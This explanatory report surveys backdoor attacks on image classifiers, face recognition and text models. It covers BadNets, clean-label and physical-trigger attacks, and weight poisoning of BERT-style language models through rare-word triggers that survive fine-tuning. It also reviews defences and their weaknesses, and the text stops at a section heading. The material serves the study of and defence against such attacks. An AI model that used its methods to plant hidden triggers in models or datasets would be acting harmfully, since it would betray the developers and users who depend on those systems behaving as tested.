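# Where backdoor attacks have been demonstrated: image and text classifiers, learning from unlabelled data, malware detectors and proofs of model ownership

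## What a backdoor is and how an attack is measured

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. On all other input, the model works as its users expect. Researchers call the pattern the trigger and the answer it produces the target label. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, give the example of a driving system that recognises stop signs but reads one with a post-it note on it as a speed limit of 80 km/h. The first backdoor attacks on deep neural networks, including BadNets, date from 2017. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, collected 183 papers on defences alone.

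Developers usually test a model by measuring how often it correctly labels data held back from training. This test does not detect a backdoor because the held-back examples do not contain the trigger.

A classifier takes an input x, which may be a picture, a sentence or a computer file, and returns a label y from a fixed list. Developers collect many labelled examples, and training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match those labels. Someone who can change the examples can therefore change which labels the classifier returns. A poisoned sample is a training example that an attacker has altered or added to plant a backdoor, and the poisoning rate is the share of such samples in the training set. Abad and colleagues found that researchers test rates of 1% and 5% most often.

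The poisoning rate depends on whether poisoned samples replace clean ones or are added to them. The definition in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) allows either, and *NT-ML* (2025) divides by the clean and poisoned samples together. With 10,000 poisoned samples and an original set of 50,000, the rate is 20% under replacement and 16.7% under addition. The difference is negligible at rates near 1%.

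### Why a model learns both rules

Write T(x) for the input x with the trigger added, and y_t for the target label. The training set then mixes clean pairs (x, y) with triggered pairs (T(x), y_t), and training looks for the model f that makes this total as small as possible:

sum of L(f(x), y) over the clean pairs + sum of L(f(T(x)), y_t) over the poisoned pairs

Here L is the loss, which measures how far the model's answer is from the label in the training set. The victim trains the model as usual, which tends to reduce both sums.

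*Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general form, with an adjustable weight on the poisoned part and a third term that penalises poisoned samples a person or program could detect. An attacker who only supplies data cannot set the weight directly, because the poisoning rate determines it. If 500 samples in a set of 50,000 are poisoned, the weight of the poisoned part relative to the clean part is 500 to 49,500, or 1 to 99.

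Such a small weight can be enough because the two sums barely conflict. The clean pairs determine the model's answers on ordinary inputs but not on triggered ones. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) illustrates this with a spam filter. An attacker takes typical spam, adds a small mark to each message and labels it "not spam". The filter can fit these messages by linking the mark to "not spam", and nothing in the ordinary mail contradicts that link. Manoj and Blum call the result "learning two classifiers in one".

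Their simplest proof uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the inputs have d features but all the clean data lies in a flat region with only s dimensions, where s is smaller than d. A trigger can push an input in a direction perpendicular to that region, along which the clean data does not vary. Training can then set the weight along that direction to whatever value the poisoned samples require without changing the answers on clean inputs. If d is large enough compared with s, a random direction will very probably work, so the attacker need not know what the clean data looks like. The number of poisoned samples the proof requires does not grow with the clean set, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the clean set grows.

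Manoj and Blum call the relevant quantity memorization capacity, which is roughly the number of irrelevant groups of inputs a type of model can label arbitrarily while still classifying the real data correctly. In some learning problems this capacity is zero. If the trigger moves an input by less than the gap between the classes, a linear learner required to keep the full gap cannot fit a sufficiently contaminated training set without error, and that failure reveals the poisoning. Their theorems cover two-class problems and a learner that simply minimises its training error, so they explain deep networks only by analogy. Deep networks have a great deal of spare capacity, though, so the analogy seems good.

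### Points of entry

The least powerful attacker supplies data, for example by uploading images to a public collection or selling a finished dataset. According to Li and colleagues, this attacker can change only the dataset, while the victim controls everything else and can clean the data before training.

An attacker who controls training, such as a company that trains models for its customers, can poison the data, change the training schedule or alter the loss, and the customer sees only the resulting model. Li and colleagues note that the company cannot change the model's structure without the customer noticing. The customer can still repair the delivered model, for example by training it further on a small clean set. Attackers can also reach the training process through shared software. Gao and colleagues judge that this route assumes the least about the attacker, who needs no access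 to the victim's data or model, and could affect the most victims.

Finally, an attacker can alter the weights of a finished model and then publish it. This may involve no poisoned samples, in which case a poisoning rate has no meaning. A user who downloads the model can inspect or modify it, but one who can only query it on someone else's server can do little more than process the inputs beforehand. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed start from a trained model, and fewer than 5% work purely on the data before training or combine stages.

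### True labels and false ones

In the attack on the spam filter, the attacker put false labels on the poisoned messages. This is a dirty-label attack, and its weakness is that a person who reads the training data may notice spam labelled "not spam". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so their labels remain correct.

Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant because a model can recognise a poisoned picture of a cat by its ears and whiskers, without using the trigger. Li and colleagues describe a common remedy: the attacker first distorts the target-class images to make their ordinary features less useful. *NT-ML* still finds clean-label attacks stealthier but less successful. The size of the target class also limits them. In CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, poisoning an entire class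 affects only 1% of the training images.

An attacker can also plant a backdoor by falsifying only the labels. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, reran one such attack, FLIP, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. False labels on 3% of the training images made the model give the target label to 99.7% of triggered test images from one chosen class. The trigger appears nowhere in that training set. To choose the false labels, the attacker first trains other models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data, then picks labels that steer the victim's training along the same path. The attack lowered clean accuracy by about three points, which is a lot for this field.

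### Evasion and targeted poisoning

An evasion attack alters the input after training, without changing the model. Its best-known form is the adversarial example, a slight change that an attacker computes for one input, using the model's weights or many queries. A backdoor attacker interferes earlier, which lets them choose almost any pattern and reuse it on any input.

A universal adversarial patch is a pattern that fools an untampered model on many different inputs. Gao and colleagues compare it to a "ghost" backdoor, but distinguish it from a real one because the model determines what the patch looks like and the patch usually succeeds less often. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) treats any pattern that reliably forces a label as a backdoor vulnerability, whether deliberate or accidental. That definition suits an inspector who has only the finished model, but not a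 developer who wants to prove that a behaviour was put there on purpose. This report therefore uses "backdoor" only for something planted.

Targeted poisoning tampers with the training data but needs no trigger. The attacker wants the trained model to mislabel one specific image, which is left unaltered. Since there is only one input to test, experimenters train the victim model repeatedly and count the runs in which the attack works. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports that the success rate of one such attack varied greatly between target images of the same class. An older kind of poisoning aims only to lower the model's overall accuracy. Its victims are likely to notice the drop, whereas a backdoor attacker wants accuracy to stay the same.

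### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is a backdoored model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that receive the target label. Both are needed to judge an attack, because a model that gives every input the target label has an ASR of 100% but is too inaccurate on other inputs to be deployed. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) follows the usual procedure of measuring clean accuracy on an unmodified test set and ASR on a second set, made by adding the trigger to test images from outside the target class.

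Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 images in ten equal classes, and an attacker has poisoned 500 of them, a rate of 1%. The model scores 94.0% on 10,000 clean test images, compared with 94.2% for a model trained without the poison. This difference of 0.2 points, or 20 images, could easily be chance, since Dey and Islam trained the same backdoored model three times and found a standard deviation of 0.35 points in clean accuracy. The experimenter then adds the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the target class, and the model gives 8,910 of them the target label. The ASR is 8,910 / 9,000, or 99%.

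The other 1,000 test images already belong to the target class, and papers count them differently. Popovic and colleagues include them so that the total stays the same whichever class the attacker picks. If all 1,000 keep their label, the ASR becomes 9,910 / 10,000, or 99.1%. *Behavior Backdoor for Deep Learning Models* (2024) includes them in the total but not in the successes. It also counts a success only where the clean model gave a different label. If the clean model gave none of the other 9,000 images the target label, the same attack has an ASR of 89.1%. The table also includes a weaker invented attack that succeeds on half of the 9,000 images.

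| How the target-class images count | Strong attack (8,910 of 9,000) | Weak attack (4,500 of 9,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| As successes and in the total | 99.1% | 55.0% |
| In the total only | 89.1% | 45.0% |

Popovic and colleagues say that including these images makes little difference, especially when the ASR is close to 100%. This is true for the strong attack, but including them matters more for weak attacks and for problems with few classes. Under their rule, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% in this ten-class example, and 50% with two classes of equal size, as in many text and malware datasets.

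A more serious difficulty is that a model may give the target label for reasons unconnected with any backdoor. Dey and Islam trained a model on clean labels only. It labelled 0.1% of triggered trucks as deer but 6.1% of triggered dogs as cats, because dogs and cats look alike. The effect can be far larger in text. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, examined attacks whose trigger is a style of writing. When they rewrote film-review sentences in the style of the Bible, a backdoored language model gave the target label to 94.7% of them, and a model with no backdoor gave it to 80.0%. Some rewritten sentences no longer resembled the training data, and others had changed meaning, so that the target label was now correct. A conventional trigger raised the rate on the same dataset from 8.9% to 100%.

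Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference between the two models, which is 14.7 points for the Bible style. This figure is fairer, but it may understate how well the attack works, because we cannot tell whether the trigger works on a sentence that a clean model already gives the target label.

Small changes to the trigger can also greatly change the ASR. When Dey and Islam tried to reproduce a published ASR of 99.9%, they put a patch in one corner of the image instead of all four and got 32.4%, with clean accuracy almost identical to the published value. Papers also differ in their datasets, models and the classes they attack, which is why *BackdoorBench* (2024) reimplements 20 attacks and 32 defences in common code and reports 11,492 pairings of the two. Outside such a benchmark, an ASR of 99% in one paper and 95% in another does not establish that the first attack is stronger.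 Papers also often omit clean accuracy, which is needed alongside ASR to judge a result. Among the defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, about 65% at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences gave an ASR, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, gave clean accuracy.

### Questions to ask of any backdoor

An attack with a high attack success rate (ASR) in the laboratory may still be impractical. Planting the backdoor may take only a few uploads to a public website, or it may require control of a company's training computers, which is much harder to get. It also matters who labels the training data. If the victim does, the attacker cannot falsify the labels and has to use correctly labelled samples.

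Backdoors also differ in what the trigger must leave intact. A sticker on a stop sign can be noticeable as long as drivers still see a stop sign. A trigger in a sentence should not change the sentence's meaning, and a trigger in a malicious program must not stop the program from running. The person who benefits is usually an outsider who wants the model to give a wrong answer at a chosen moment, but it can be the model's own developer, who plants a backdoor to recognise stolen copies later.

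## Backdoors in image classifiers

In the earliest experiments on images, the attacker had almost complete control of training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who specifies a network's structure, hires someone else to train it, and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on test images the trainer has never seen.

A trainer who could change the network's structure could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer. Gu and colleagues asked whether poisoned training data could make a single network of the customer's design both classify images normally and respond to the trigger.

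Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and a network with 99.5% accuracy. The trigger was a bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in a corner that is dark in every clean image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. In one version of the attack, the network was trained to label triggered images of one digit as another, and they tried all 90 combinations. The error rate on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, and at most 0.09% of triggered images did not get the attacker's label. In a harder version, the network had to add one to every triggered digit, so it had to recognise both the digit and the trigger. It failed on 0.56% of triggered images, close to the original network's 0.50% error rate on clean ones. Some of the pattern detectors in the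 backdoored network's first layer had specialised in detecting the trigger.

The traffic-sign experiment used 8,612 images of American stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. Gu and colleagues digitally added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to some of the signs and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. Depending on the sticker (a yellow square, a bomb or a flower), the trained network classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. For the network trained with the bomb sticker, however, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer could have noticed by checking each class separately.

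Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, so it shows that a physical trigger can work but not how often.

Gu and colleagues' last experiment concerned transfer learning, in which a developer takes a network trained for one task and retrains part of it for another. The victim downloads the backdoored network trained on American signs, keeps its early layers, and retrains the final ones from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% accurate on signs with the trigger. Starting from an American network without the backdoor, the same procedure gave 72.7% and 70.2%. The neurons that had fired only for the trigger in the backdoored American network still did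 so after retraining. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into those neurons by 20 before handing over the network, accuracy on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1%, although accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

The backdoor survived the transfer in a weaker form. The attacker could make the Swedish network err more often but did not choose which wrong answer it gave, because the victim had replaced the layers that produce the answer. Later attacks on pre-trained encoders also rely on victims reusing early layers.

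### Fewer samples and no control of training

Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who ran the training and so had no reason to limit the number of poisoned images. They reported that the digit attack worked even when only 10% of the training images were poisoned. When Turner, Tsipras and Mądry repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), poisoning about 75 of the 50,000 training images (0.15%) was enough.

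Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker who does not control training. This attacker might be an insider on a data-collection team who slips a few photographs into the training set of a face-recognition system, without knowing the network's structure or the other photographs. The experiments used about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the image as the target person with a confidence above 0.85, a stricter criterion than the one usually used for attack success rate (ASR).

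The smallest attack used five slightly noisy copies of one photograph, labelled with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the network gave that name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. This attack is closer to targeted poisoning than to a backdoor as defined here, because it works only on near-copies of a single picture.

A trigger that works on any face required more samples. When Chen and colleagues edited a medium-sized pair of glasses onto faces, 57 poisoned samples gave an attack success rate of around 90%. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.5% and 98.0%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning, and different glasses did not activate the backdoor. The 57 samples are about 0.01% of all the images, but they would make up roughly a tenth of those labelled as the target person, because the dataset has an average of about 470 images per person.

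The trigger can also be fainter in training than in use. Chen and colleagues blended the glasses into the training images so faintly that a person would hardly notice them, then tested the network with solid glasses. With 57 poisoned samples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time for purple sunglasses. It succeeded only 7.25% of the time for large black-framed glasses, probably because they cover less of the face, and needed about ten times as many samples to do as well.

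To test the attack with real glasses, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends from five angles each. They trained on photographs of four people plus some digitally edited images, and tested on the fifth person. With sunglasses, the attack succeeded on every photograph of two of the five people after 40 poisoned samples, but never on every photograph of the other three, even with 200. Reading glasses were less effective. With 80 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded on at least one of each person's five photographs (20%).

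Chen and colleagues also tried some simple defences. Counting the images per label did not help, because the counts vary widely in clean data. Discarding the 5% of images farthest from the average image removed no poisoned samples. They then took a face network trained on clean data and retrained only its last layer. An attack that blended a cartoon into the images then needed 1,154 poisoned samples to pass 90% success, where 230 had been enough before. An attack that blended in random noise became easier, reaching 99.9% with only 11 samples.

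### Correct labels

Chen's attack still needs false labels, which a fairly modest inspection can expose. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score how well each label fitted its image in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. About 20 of the poisoned images were among the 300 whose labels fitted worst.

A clean-label attack avoids such mismatches between image and label, but adding the trigger to otherwise unaltered images of the target class is not enough. Even when Turner and colleagues poisoned 25% of the target class this way, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

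The reason is how training adjusts the weights. The usual loss for one image is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. Training pushes that label's score up in proportion to 1 − p. If the network already recognises a bird with p = 0.99, then 1 − p is only 0.01, and the network learns almost nothing from the trigger in the corner. If the bird is so hard to recognise that p = 0.2, then 1 − p is 0.8, and the push is 80 times as large. The trigger looks the same in every poisoned image, so it is the easiest feature for the network to connect with the label.

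Turner and colleagues therefore made the images harder to classify before adding the trigger. One method used an image generator to blend each picture slightly towards another class. The other took an image x with label y and searched for a nearby image x' that a separately trained classifier finds as difficult as possible:

maximise L(x', y) over all x' within a distance ε of x

If ε is small enough, a person still sees a bird and agrees with the label. With 75 such images, or 0.15% of the training set, Turner and colleagues achieved an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. The dirty-label attack was very effective with the same number of images, so using correct labels makes the attack less effective.

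They checked the explanation by following the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger in place, the loss was as low as on clean images or lower, but it stayed high throughout training when they removed the trigger from the same images. The network had evidently learned the trigger rather than the distorted birds.

However, making the poisoned images hard to classify is not enough on its own to make the attack work well. The generated blends worked less well than the images altered to confuse a classifier, and heavy random noise made the attack fail. Turner and colleagues suggest that a blurry or noisy image contains little evidence for any class, so the network can fit it with only a weak link between trigger and label, which cannot override the clear features of a real test image. An image altered to confuse a classifier contains features of a wrong class, so the network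 has to learn to answer "bird" despite them. It has to do the same when the attacker later puts the trigger on a picture of a truck.

Developers often flip and crop training images at random to make a network more robust, and this made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Placing copies in all four corners restored the attack and raised the ASR. Flipping and cropping may help to explain the 32.4% that Dey and Islam obtained with a patch in a single corner. The attack required at least 300 images when the four-corner trigger was faint. Networks trained on a faint trigger again responded to a more visible one. Wherever the faint version had an ASR above 20%, the fully visible version reached nearly 100%.

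An attacker can also poison too many images. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every training image in the target class, the network relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified clean images of that class.

### Everyday objects as triggers

An attacker who activates a backdoor by editing pixels needs access to the image after the camera has taken it, but one who wears the trigger only has to walk past the camera. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested worn triggers on a larger scale than Chen and colleagues had. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven triggers: sunglasses, a bandana, earrings, white tape, coloured stickers and two temporary tattoos. They then labelled the poisoned photographs with false names and retrained the last layers of existing face-recognition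 networks.

With 25% of the training set poisoned, every trigger except the earrings had an attack success rate of 98% to 100% in the VGG16 network, and accuracy on clean images was at least 98%. The earrings' success rate was only 69%, and clean accuracy dropped to 92%. The network relies mainly on features in the middle of the face, and earrings hang at the edge. Wenger and colleagues found that digitally moving the earrings onto the face raised their success rate to 99%, while moving the sunglasses off the face lowered theirs from 99% to 81%.

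Few attackers could poison a quarter of a training set. Wenger and colleagues also simulated an attacker who could supply photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the data, with a quarter of those photographs poisoned. The attack's success rate was still 100% with sunglasses as the trigger, but fell to 85% with stickers and 68% with tape. The attacker may not need to photograph people wearing the trigger, because networks trained on digitally inserted sunglasses and bandanas responded about as well to the real objects. Chen and colleagues had needed some real photographs, perhaps because their attacker supplied far fewer poisoned samples.

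Much lower poisoning rates seem possible with a method designed for physical conditions. *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021) reports an attack success rate of 82% on a face-recognition network with 0.5% of samples poisoned. Without the method's "physical transformations", the success rate was below 11%.

### Five standard defences

Five defences published in 2018 and 2019 have become standard baselines. Each relies on a trace that a backdoor is expected to leave, and fails when that trace is missing.

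Activation clustering and spectral signatures both search the training data for poisoned samples. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records the activations, meaning the outputs of the neurons in a late layer, for every image with a given label. Activation clustering divides these into two groups and looks for a group that appears to be poisoned, often because it is unusually small. Spectral signatures, which researchers have also tried on malware files, finds the direction v in which the activations vary most. It gives each image the score

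((h − m) · v)²

where h is the image's activation vector and m is the average for that label. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and retrains the network. Both methods assume that poisoned images activate the network differently from clean images with the same label.

Neural Cleanse inspects a finished network and needs a few clean images but no training data. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes it, the defender takes each label in turn and searches for the smallest change that moves images of all other classes to that label. If the network has a backdoor, the trigger provides a shortcut, so the change for the target label should be unusually small. The defender then computes an anomaly index for the smallest change:

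|size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Suppose the sizes for ten labels are 20, 88, 92, 95, 98, 102, 105, 108, 112 and 120. The median is 100 and the MAD is 8, so the label with size 20 has an index of 80 / 11.9, or about 6.7. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation* says that a network above this threshold is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, which seems too confident. If the sizes for a clean network follow a bell curve, about 2% of labels will fall that far below the median by chance, so a clean network with ten labels has roughly a one in five chance of having at least one such label. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes false alarms with a different cause. For an unpoisoned class in CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger"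 that looked like an aeroplane, so the network labelled images containing it as aeroplanes. The search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the kind of patch it was designed to find.

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes neurons that stay mostly inactive, and trains the rest a little more on clean data. Gu and colleagues had seen such neurons in their traffic-sign networks, where some fired only for the trigger. The method requires trusted clean images and works best if the backdoor and the ordinary task use separate neurons. People who steal models can use the same method to try to remove the owner's watermark.

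STRIP checks inputs while the network is in use. It blends each incoming image with several random clean images and examines the labels the network gives the blends. These labels should vary for an ordinary image, because blending obscures its content, but a triggered image should keep producing the target label because the trigger still dominates. STRIP measures this variety as entropy, −Σ p log p over the label probabilities, and flags inputs with low entropy. The method assumes that the trigger remains visible after blending.

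Wenger and colleagues tested four of these defences on their physical triggers, again at a poisoning rate of 25%. They left out fine-pruning because they assume the defender has no trusted data. The table gives the share of backdoored networks that Neural Cleanse flagged, and the share of poisoned or triggered photographs that each of the other three defences caught.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
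|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured stickers | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

Activation clustering also wrongly flagged 58% to 74% of clean photographs, so its figures look better than they are. Removing the images that spectral signatures caught and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Wenger and colleagues attribute these poor results to the physical triggers. The activations for people wearing these objects overlapped heavily with those for people without them, perhaps because the networks already treat such objects as normal parts of a photograph. That overlap would probably make fine-pruning harder too.

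The high poisoning rate may also have contributed to the failures. If 25% of the photographs are falsely labelled with the target's name and the remaining 75% are spread over ten people, about three quarters of the photographs under that label are poisoned. A defence that works by finding a small, odd group within a label will struggle with any trigger, physical or digital. This does not apply to Neural Cleanse or STRIP, which do not use the training data, so their failures are better evidence against them.

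### How far to trust the reported results

Most published defences have been tested under relatively easy conditions. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks most often used in these tests are BadNets and Chen's blending attack, both from 2017. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get around it. The other papers provide little evidence of how well their defences would work once public.

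Abad and colleagues tested 15 defences on three datasets, four network designs and five attacks. The 15 included two of the five standard defences, spectral signatures and Neural Cleanse. With spectral signatures on CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate was 41.4% when 0.5% of the training set was poisoned and 95.3% when 20% was poisoned. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors could detect successful BadNets backdoors in several network designs, but they missed successful backdoors from Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

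Newer defences did better, but not on every dataset. On MNIST, NAD and PDB kept the ASR at around 10% to 18% with clean accuracy above 90%. On ImageNet-1K, NAD destroyed the network's clean accuracy and PDB did not finish within ten hours. Only Metasift worked well on ImageNet-1K, with an ASR below 1% and clean accuracy of about 71%, but on CIFAR-100 it left clean accuracy at about 12%, too low for the network to be useful.

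Some of these results probably understate how well the defences can work, because Abad and colleagues used default settings and acknowledge that tuning would have helped several of them. But a developer facing an unknown attack would not know which settings to choose. When they repeated one CIFAR-100 experiment ten times, the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defences, so a good result from a single run may be due to luck. A good published result is therefore weak evidence that a defence will work on a different dataset or attack.

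Small datasets also make attacks look easier than they are. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* planted backdoors in three simple classifiers using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. Two were linear (logistic regression and a support vector machine), and the third was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The trigger was a white square in the corner, and the poisoning rates were 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 training images. The ASR was between 96.7% and 100% in every case. Clean accuracy fell by at most 1.2 points on MNIST and 3.3 points on Fashion-MNIST. The random forest was the most accurate on clean images, and its ASR on MNIST was 100% at every poisoning rate.

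Backdoors are therefore not limited to deep networks, but the conditions in these experiments strongly favoured the attacker. The square always appears in the same corner, which is otherwise dark in MNIST images. A linear classifier can give those pixels large weights without changing its answers on clean digits, much as in Manoj and Blum's proof, and a decision tree only has to check whether one of them is bright. Even the lowest poisoning rate means 400 poisoned images, over five times as many as Turner and colleagues needed on CIFAR-10, where the training set was six times larger. The experiments also did not include random flips and crops, which had made a corner trigger nearly useless for Turner and colleagues.

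## Backdoors in text classifiers and language models

Backdoor triggers are harder to hide in text than in images. Chen and colleagues could make a trigger in a photograph almost invisible, but an attacker can't change a word by degrees, so a reader can see every change. The trigger also has to preserve the text's meaning. Someone who wants an abusive comment to pass a toxicity filter gains nothing if the comment is no longer abusive.

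Text is easier to attack in other ways. A typed phrase reaches the model exactly as the attacker wrote it, whereas a sticker on a stop sign has to work at any angle and in any light. Language also has many rare words and unusual constructions, so an attacker can easily find a pattern that clean training data almost never contains.

### An inserted sentence

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, attacked a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. An LSTM is a neural network that processes a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary. The attacker can add reviews to the training data but knows nothing about the model's structure. Dai and Chen took negative reviews from the film site IMDB, inserted a trigger, which was a bland sentence about having watched a film, labelled the results positive and added them to 10,000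 clean training reviews. They tried triggers of 5, 10 and 15 words. The table gives the ASR on 300 negative test reviews containing the trigger, averaged over five runs.

| Poisoned reviews added | 5-word trigger | 10-word trigger | 15-word trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (0.5%) | 57.5% | 72.6% | 78.4% |
| 100 (1%) | 82.0% | 90.3% | 95.5% |
| 200 (2%) | 96.8% | 98.2% | 98.3% |
| 500 (5%) | 98.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% |

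Clean accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 84.4%, compared with 84.5% for a model without the backdoor. That model mislabels about 15% of reviews, so it would probably label some of the triggered negative reviews positive too. The figures for 50 poisoned reviews therefore overstate the trigger's effect somewhat, but with 200 or more there is little doubt that the trigger works.

Dai and Chen inserted the trigger sentence at random positions during training, often in the middle of another sentence, so that the model would respond to it anywhere. In an attack, they could then put it where it read naturally. The poisoned training reviews look much stranger than the reviews used in the attack, and they all share one sentence. A follow-up, *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020), exploits this weakness by searching the training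 data for the trigger sentence's words.

### Rare words in downloaded weights

Many developers now build a text classifier by fine-tuning a downloaded language model instead of training one from scratch. They take a model such as BERT, already trained on a large body of text, and train it a little further on their own labelled examples. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, asked whether someone who publishes the weights of such a model could plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. The victim here adjusts every weight, using clean data that the attacker may never see, whereas the victim in the traffic-sign experiment by Gu and colleagues kept the early layers of the downloaded network unchanged.

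Let L_P be the loss on triggered inputs with the target label, and L_FT the loss on the victim's clean data. One fine-tuning step with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇L_FT, where the gradient ∇ is the direction in which a loss rises fastest. The backdoor loss L_P then changes by approximately

−η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, L_P rises, and fine-tuning weakens the backdoor. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the poisoned weights to minimise

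L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term penalises weights at which the victim's training would weaken the backdoor, and λ sets the size of the penalty. An attacker without the victim's data can estimate L_FT on a public dataset for a similar task.

Kurita and colleagues also exploited the rarity of their triggers, five meaningless letter combinations, in ordinary text. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, which training adjusts mainly when the word appears. The victim's data hardly ever contains the triggers, so fine-tuning barely changes their embeddings. Before training the backdoor, Kurita and colleagues replaced these embeddings with the average embedding of ten words strongly associated with the target label, such as words of praise if the label was "positive".

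The experiments tested the attack on film-review sentences (the SST-2 dataset), offensive posts (OffensEval) and spam emails (Enron). The target labels were "positive", "not toxic" and "not spam". Because the texts differ in length, the attacker inserted one trigger word into a film-review sentence, three into a post and 30 into an email. Half of the attacker's own training examples contained triggers, but this high poisoning rate has no drawback for the attacker, because the victim never receives those examples. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) of the full method after the victim's fine-tuning.

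| Victim's task | Model without backdoor | Attacker has the victim's data | Attacker has only similar data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity | 7.3% | 100% | 96.7% to 100% |
| Spam | 0.4% | 57.8% | 60.5% |

Performance on clean sentiment and toxicity data stayed within about one point of normal. On spam, it stayed that close only when the attacker had the victim's data. When the attacker had only similar data, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances the two classes, fell from 99.0 to 68.8, which a victim would notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect spam is harder because the emails contain so many clear signs of being spam, such as repeated mentions of get-rich-quick schemes. As with Turner and colleagues' distorted birds, the trigger has to override the input's other features.

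Simply training on poisoned data, without the full method, also gave an ASR of 100% on sentiment classification when the attacker used Yelp or Amazon reviews. With IMDB reviews, this simpler attack reached only 14.5% and lowered clean accuracy by almost ten points, while the full method still reached 100%.

The attack's success also depended on the victim's training settings. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and used smaller batches of data, the ASR on sentiment fell to between 50% and 63%. The same settings modestly lowered the accuracy of a model without a backdoor, from 92.9% to 90.9%. More aggressive fine-tuning is therefore a partial defence, although the toxicity backdoor still had an ASR of at least 82%.

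A company name is less likely to make a reader suspicious than a stray pair of letters. Kurita and colleagues repeated the sentiment attack with the names of five technology companies as triggers and again obtained an ASR of 100%, with 92% clean accuracy. A company could use such a backdoor to make a classifier label reviews of its products as positive.

Kurita and colleagues looked for planted words by inserting each word in the vocabulary into sample texts and measuring how often the label changed. Most rare words have little effect, so a rare word that changes nearly every label stands out. This worked for sentiment and toxicity but less clearly for spam, where the triggers were weaker. The method tests words only one at a time, so it could miss a trigger that requires several words together.

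### What a fluency filter catches

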